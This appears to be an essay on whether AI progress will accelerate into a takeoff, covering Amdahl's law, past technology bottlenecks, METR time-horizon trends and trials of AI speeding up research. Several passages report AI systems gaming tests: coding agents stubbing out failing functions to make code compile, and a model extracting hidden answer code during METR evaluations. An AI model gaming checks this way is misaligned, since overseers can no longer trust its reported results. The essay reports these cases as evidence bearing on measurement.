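In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson said that the brain seems to consist of many different modules, and that a single mental task may use a lot of them. If a task takes equal time in each of fifty modules, making one of them instant saves only 2%. He therefore proposed using the past half-century of ordinary software development as a guide to AI, unless someone gives specific reasons to expect a difference. AI Impacts reports that he could change his mind if shown examples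 of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

Hanson left AI in the early 1990s, when most practical systems relied on rules written by hand. Computers were too slow to show what very large neural networks could do, so he could not include them among the "reasonable choices" he compared. His testimony is good evidence about improvements within an established approach, but much weaker evidence about replacing one approach with another.

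### No silver bullet

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development would improve software productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. He divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. The accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as having to write in machine code.

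Most of the big gains up to then had come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level programming languages, for example, had raised productivity at least fivefold. But removing all the remaining accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if it took up more than nine-tenths of all effort, which Brooks doubted. He also didn't expect AI to help much, since the hard part of programming is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

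Brooks thought many improvements together should eventually produce a tenfold gain, and he advised teams to start with a simple working program and add to it piece by piece. He saw computer hardware as the exception, whose performance for the price had improved a millionfold in thirty years.

### Amdahl's law

Brooks's point about nine-tenths is a case of a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl had put forward in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

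overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 20 days remain, so the project is only five times faster. The table shows the overall speed-up for different shares of the work done instantly.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | If that share becomes 10 times faster | If that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
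| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, steady automation can produce an intelligence explosion, although people usually cite the law against one. Suppose AI makes half the work instant today and another 10% of the original work instant each year. The overall speed-up is then 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 in successive years, and infinite the year after, which is hyperbolic growth. The law counts against an explosion only if some of the work resists automation for a long time, or if automated work still takes significant time. For example, if AI made every task ten times faster, the overall speed-up would stop at ten.

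### Whether people can work around a bottleneck

Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in 2017 that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts inevitably become bottlenecks. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing for lack of wheat in 1200.

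Yudkowsky also guesses that progress might be 50 times faster if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, but at most 5 times faster if their computers became 1,000 times faster instead. Under Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain means that human thinking takes up about 98% of the time, while a fivefold gain means that waiting for computers takes up 80%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe the same project. The fiftyfold guess depends on researchers changing how they work, and Yudkowsky does say that they would run smaller and quicker experiments. How far they could do so is unsettled, and the computing bottleneck in the formal models raises the same question.

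*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had earlier tried to show that self-improvement would slow toward a halt. It simulates a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and pick the best discoveries left. On average, the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that discoveries become exponentially harder, so exponentially growing effort brings only linear progress. He then assumes the same exponential decline for a self-improving AI, and its progress falls toward zero.

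The simulation doesn't support that conclusion. With these settings, total impact should grow roughly with the square root of total effort until researchers have put in about a third of the effort that all the discoveries would take. This would give the first three researchers 816, 338 and 259 points, close to Chollet's averages. Under a square-root rule, exponentially growing effort still produces exponential progress, at half the growth rate. An AI whose research speed rose in proportion to its knowledge would make steady linear progress until good discoveries became scarce, which is neither an explosion nor the stagnation that Chollet describes.

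### The AI winters

AI has also hit bottlenecks. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences, and some of them expected to solve machine translation within three to five years. In 1966 a US government committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then cut its support for AI research. These cuts and similar ones in the United States became known as the first AI winter.

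The second slump in AI followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation began using one in 1980 to configure customers' computer orders, and other companies followed. But engineers had to add and revise the rules by hand, which became more expensive as the systems grew. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and AI did not regain its earlier prominence until neural networks became widely used after 2012.

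The AI winters are good evidence that funding and confidence grew unevenly, but weaker evidence that ability did. During the second winter, one method stopped being useful, but chess programs kept improving at a fairly steady pace, and the computers that neural networks would later need kept getting faster. This fits the cascade of S-curves, though the next curve took unusually long to become visible.

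### Forty years of electric motors

Factories adopted electricity slowly even though the technology worked. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share did not reach about half until around 1920.

Steam-powered factories had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. At first, most owners who bought an electric motor put it in the engine's place and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But that usually required a new factory,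 and few owners wanted to tear down one that still made money.

Productivity in American manufacturing then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, compared with less than 1% a year in the decade before. This followed about forty years in which the technology had only modest effects. A bottleneck can therefore hold back a technology's benefits until people redesign the work around it, and then much of the improvement comes at once rather than gradually.

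### Driverless cars

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. A year and a half later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google began its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

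A self-driving car that can complete 99% of journeys still needs a driver, and handling the remaining situations took much longer than the early progress suggested. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber later sold the project. California suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025.

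By November 2026 the figure was more than half a million. That month, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune) reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The article also reported that California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, though it said the incidents had caused no crashes or injuries. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

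Driverless cars have therefore had early leaps, a long stretch of missed forecasts, fast growth and new setbacks. Forecasters who expected them by 2017 or 2020 were wrong about the date, but people who took those misses as proof that the cars would never work were also wrong. The freeway pause also shows why a good average safety record isn't enough. Cars that are much safer than people overall can still fail in a situation that most drivers would understand, and regulators may respond by closing a whole class of roads to them.

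### Half a million lines in eleven days

In 2026 several software projects broke the old rules of thumb about large systems. The clearest case is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. He used a pre-release version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which employs him and owns Bun.

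Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to rewrite them, with no time for other improvements. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, he finished in 11 days for about $165,000. That is roughly 33 times faster in calendar time, whereas Brooks had ruled out a tenfold gain from any one development in a decade.

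The work went unevenly. Within minutes of starting, the agents began undoing one another's changes. Later the code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and the computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code took about two of the 11 days, while getting the tests to pass took about five. Eight weeks after Sumner merged the new code, Bun still offered it only as a preview version, although Anthropic's own coding tool had been using it for three weeks. Once writing the code became fast, checking it took up most of the time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

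Another example besides Bun is GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt it as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI that cost about $120,000. He estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

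Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, has changed even more. Brooks argued that it would not save labour, because it took so much work that engineers had verified only a few substantial programs. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel later took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found.

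### What these tasks have in common

All of these projects had a clear test of success. Bun's test suite runs more than a million individual checks, and because it is written in a different language from both the old and new versions, it worked equally well on each. In the verification project, a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a similar task, in which Claude turned a famously difficult proof into a form that a computer can check.

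In Brooks's terms, the rewrite of Bun was almost entirely accidental work, because people had already decided what every part of the program should do and the old code recorded their decisions. His arithmetic allows very large gains when so much of the work is accidental. His other objection to verification also still applies to the new proofs, because a proof only establishes that a program meets its specification, and someone still has to write the right specification. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, which is valuable but doesn't establish that a program does what its users need.

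So the rule that large systems resist change is now much weaker for well-tested software, while Brooks's distinction has held up. There is also some evidence of large gains on new software. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers started from an empty repository. It grew to about a million lines in five months, all written by AI agents. Output rose as the team grew to seven, contrary to the usual experience with added workers. But *Harness engineering* measures output by the number of changes merged, about 3.5 per engineer per day, and not by how useful they were.

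The savings can also look larger than they are. Sumner says that without AI his team would never have rewritten Bun and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. AI therefore made possible a rewrite that had not been worth a year of three engineers' time, rather than freeing them for a year.

### Skills that need practice in the world

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI which automates AI research would not quickly become superhuman at everything else, because most work has no test suite. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre can only optimise for the tests it has there, so its scores could rise sharply while its ability in the outside world barely changed.

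Reed starts from the claim that AI systems, like people, become good at what they practise. Because code is text, programmers have left a huge public record of their work. For most other jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of the job itself. Learning to negotiate from such writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because even a thousandfold improvement doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. Simulations wouldn't solve it either, because their designers would need to know in advance how customers, voters or enemies would react.

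Even in programming, a test captures only part of what people want. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test of fixing software faults. When Sumner asked his agents to get the code to compile, they substituted empty placeholders for the functions that caused errors, and he had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. The finished port passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults.

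A reader of Reed's essay objected that the ability to generalise may arrive suddenly once training passes some threshold, as it has in some small neural networks. AI might also get enough practice in industries where it is easy to deploy, and carry what it learns there over to others. In reply to similar objections, Reed argues that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell a better learning method from a worse one without a varied set of real problems to try them on. That seems too strong, since they could test a method on games, software and simulated worlds that were new to it. Success there would be some evidence of a general ability to learn, though not proof that the method would work in a boardroom or on a battlefield.

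Driverless cars support Reed's view that practice matters. Waymo's cars had driven billions of miles in simulation and many millions on real roads, but a highway patrol roadblock still confused one of them. People, however, learn to drive in well under a few hundred hours. Byrnes expects someone to discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently, in which case the need for practice might delay AI systems by weeks instead of decades.

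AI systems can also pool their experience, which weakens Reed's claim that practice has to happen slowly, one step after another. The 270 million miles in Waymo's analysis equal about 400 lifetimes of typical American driving, and engineers can apply what they learn from any of those miles to every car. Pooling works best when results come quickly. A thousand cars can collect a thousand days of driving in one day, but adding laboratories won't reveal in a day whether a drug prevents a disease that takes ten years to develop.

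## Whether measured AI progress is smooth, accelerating or levelling off

AI performance has been tracked for much less time than the performance of chips or solar modules. The best-known record comes from METR, a research nonprofit that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them automatically. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI system about six tries at every task and fits this curve to the results:

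log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β measures how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β), is the task length at which the curve gives even odds. For example, if a system has a one-hour horizon and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, it would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

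A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so someone who already knows the code would often be faster. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

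### From seven months to four

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then revised the set of tasks and recalculated the trend, with these results:

| Starting date of the trend | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
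|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, whereas exponential growth at a constant rate would give about the same doubling time in every row. Progress may be accelerating continuously, or it may have sped up once, around 2024, when companies began training models to reason in writing before answering. METR's test of the hyperbola can't show which is right, because its data ended in March 2025, before much of the faster growth.

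Some of the speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times as long on the revised tasks. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the implied doubling time from 187 days to 148.

The next table gives METR's estimates for some leading systems and the pace of growth from each one to the next.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Days per doubling since previous row |
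|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 174 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 62 |

The pace varies almost fourfold over periods of a few months, though measurement error could account for much of this apparent unevenness. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. At that steady pace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon would have grown to 6.4 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, which is within the range for that model.

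People who followed the trend closely were surprised in both directions. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding one kind of training. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025) reported that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours half a year later. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the old trend. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) said in March that Opus 4.6 had already reached half that length, and that she considered her forecast much too conservative.

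### Where the measurements run out

The newest estimates are the least reliable, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The estimates also depend increasingly on how METR analyses its data. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent figures by up to 20%.

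In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the top of its range. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR gave no precise estimates above that level because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to estimate 87 hours for Mythos Preview. If its title is right, the model was about six months ahead of the trend. That is a lot of AI progress, but a small jump compared with the ten-year discontinuities that AI Impacts looked for in other technologies.

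Cheating then made the measurements even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three robust. Depending on which estimate an analyst plotted, progress would seem to have stopped or accelerated sharply.

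In November 2026, METR updated its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

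### An S-curve that levelled off too early

METR considered an S-curve in its original study but judged it a poor fit, because growth showed no sign of slowing and small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The S-curve it estimated had an inflection point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had been slowing for eight months.

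A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best systems of mid-2025 had time horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes on METR's figures at the time, so an inflection point then would imply a ceiling of between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between the fitted horizon and METR's estimate. Three of the curves have separate parts for a model's basic ability and for its reasoning. The last column shows the square root of the mean squared error, which is a typical error in minutes.

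| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The rows are not comparable, although the single S-curve seems to fit much better, because the curves were chosen by different criteria. Ge and colleagues chose the single S-curve to minimise squared error in minutes, which is also the measure used in the table. METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that a 10% error counts equally for every system. The two-part curves were chosen to make the observed successes and failures on individual tasks as likely as possible.

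Measuring error in squared minutes also gives the newest systems far more weight. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the total, while a 100% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. The last row shows that the comparison can mislead. A curve with two exponential parts becomes METR's exponential if the reasoning part contributes nothing, so it should be able to fit at least as well, yet its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off.

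Later systems soon exceeded the implied ceiling. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems. That estimate's range started below two hours, so it didn't rule out the S-curve. But the range for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, and the later estimate for Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more. METR's revised tasks had raised its estimates for models from the spring of 2025 by only 18% to 29%, too little to explain the difference. The old exponential was also wrong, because it rose too slowly to match the new estimates.

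The curve made of two S-shaped parts is harder to judge. Its inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off, but by then the best systems had become too capable for METR's original tasks. The model also allows for new breakthroughs, as in the theorem about multiplied S-curves. Unless its supporters specify in advance what counts as a new component, continued growth could mean either that the model was wrong or that another component had appeared.

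### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve paper in the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post that also discussed the airspeed record. He ranked the paper first in a list of forecasts that had predicted a levelling off too soon, ahead of the solar forecasts and United Nations projections that birth rates would stop falling. He accepted that every exponential must end, but pointed out that this is no reason to expect one to end just when someone analyses the data.

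Applied to AI, his rule that an unexplained trend should last about as long again gives another seven years, counting from 2019. Under the probability distribution he assumed, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of ending within the next x years:

x / (T + x)

With T equal to 7 and x equal to 2, the chance is 2/9, or 22%.

Alexander concedes that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date. If the trend is instead the faster growth that began around the start of 2024, it was about two and a half years old when he wrote and had about a 44% chance of ending within two years. He also admits that he doesn't know what his assumed distribution means for AI.

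The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or speeding up, and METR's seven-month doubling trend had arguably sped up before Alexander wrote. He regards the rule as a last resort for people who can't estimate causes such as future spending on data centres or the pace of algorithmic progress. The rule is a good answer to someone who expects a plateau merely because all exponentials end, but it is poor evidence that this trend will last until 2033.

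### Checking the trend

Two later analyses examined whether METR's method might have produced the exponential. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

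This changes some individual horizons substantially, especially for systems from the GPT-4 era, but the overall trend remains. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results matched METR's plot almost perfectly after rescaling. They explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth. They warn that for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, the relationship between length and difficulty could be flat or steep again, so a future burst or stall in the time horizon might come from the tasks instead of the AI.

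*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's figures for how long each task takes people. METR treats these times as exact, even when few people attempted a task or nobody completed it. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

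The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time, though an error that grows with task length would. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

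### A broader index with a steeper slope

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a broader measure is a useful check. One is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Unlike time horizons, points on this index have no meaning outside it, but the index can include tests unrelated to how long a task takes a person.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate for capabilities more generally as progress at roughly twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

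This is the best evidence of a recent change of slope, but it covers one company for about a year, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A single change of slope could also be either a move from one steady rate to a faster one, as in Hanson's growth modes, or part of a runaway process, in which the slope would keep rising. How much of the change came from AI's own help with research is a separate question.

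### Sudden gains in security and mathematics

Some abilities have improved much more abruptly than the index. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI systems can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

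The hardest network had no planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The test was still easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards.

A model can go from no successes to success in every run without an equally sudden change in underlying skill. As with the 1,000-step task discussed earlier, steady gains at each step can turn almost certain failure into likely success. The practical change is just as abrupt whether the skill improved suddenly or gradually, since an attacker cares about getting into the network.

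Another jump appears in a less all-or-nothing measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If the true figure is near 30, Astra arrived about three years ahead of the trend. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

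The advances in mathematics were also abrupt. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, for three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

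On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

These results show a very large gain in ability, but it was probably less sudden than their dates suggest. An open problem stays open until someone completes a proof, so near misses leave no record. The October results also appeared together because OpenAI released them together. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That works out to progress on about 9% of them, which suggests that problems vary widely in difficulty even within research mathematics.

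Ordinary tests can no longer measure such gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. A chart of either score will be nearly flat from now on, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

### Failures on easy questions and ordinary work

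Other tests published in November 2026 show that some abilities still lag far behind. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, consists of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped a great deal with text but much less with images. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. They built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, but it is still good evidence that the weaknesses exist.

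In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

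Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two systems can therefore have similar index scores even when one is much more useful for a particular job.

METR's November update found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests are small, rely on human judgement and cover work that two research groups do. But AI would have to do this kind of work to run its own research, so these failures matter more for takeoff than failures at reading pictures.

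### Why the average looks smooth

METR's data show uneven progress when examined one task at a time. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system tried the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. For most tasks, then, a system either consistently succeeds or consistently fails, and progress on each task is close to a single jump from failure to success.

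The total rises smoothly because it has many parts and these steps come at different times. METR's tasks range in length from a few seconds to about 30 hours, so each new system masters some of them and later systems master others. If all 228 tasks were equally difficult, the same improvement in ability would produce one huge jump, so abrupt progress on individual tasks is not what makes the total smooth.

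If AI masters an average of ten tasks per quarter, at independent times, the number in a given quarter will typically differ from the average by about three, or 30%. If the average is a hundred, the number will typically differ by about ten, or 10%. A broad index will therefore look steadier than a narrow one even if every ability improves in leaps. Test makers add to this effect when they replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones.

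Averaging doesn't smooth out a jump whose cause affects many abilities at once. If a new training method let AI do twenty extra tasks in the same quarter, the count would rise from ten to thirty, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove the jump. The arrival of reasoning models may have been such a cause. AI that sped up research in every area would be another, so a lasting change in the slope of a broad index is better evidence of a takeoff than a leap on any single test. A smooth index is much less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because a sudden gain in hacking ability could lead to great harm while barely moving the average.

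## Tests and company records of AI speeding up AI research

AI can drive its own progress only if better AI makes the next improvement arrive sooner. Researchers have tested this by timing people working with and without AI, and by giving AI models and human experts the same research problems. AI companies also publish records of their own work. Those records cover the research that matters most, but the companies choose what to release, and much of what they count isn't progress.

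### Programmers with and without AI

The best-controlled evidence comes from two trials that METR (2026) ran with experienced developers of open-source software. For the 2025 trial, 16 developers listed 246 tasks on large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20%.

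That trial ran from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of later models. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup developers believed they had and the slowdown METR measured is still relevant, because most later figures rely on people's beliefs about their own speed.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

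METR considers these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

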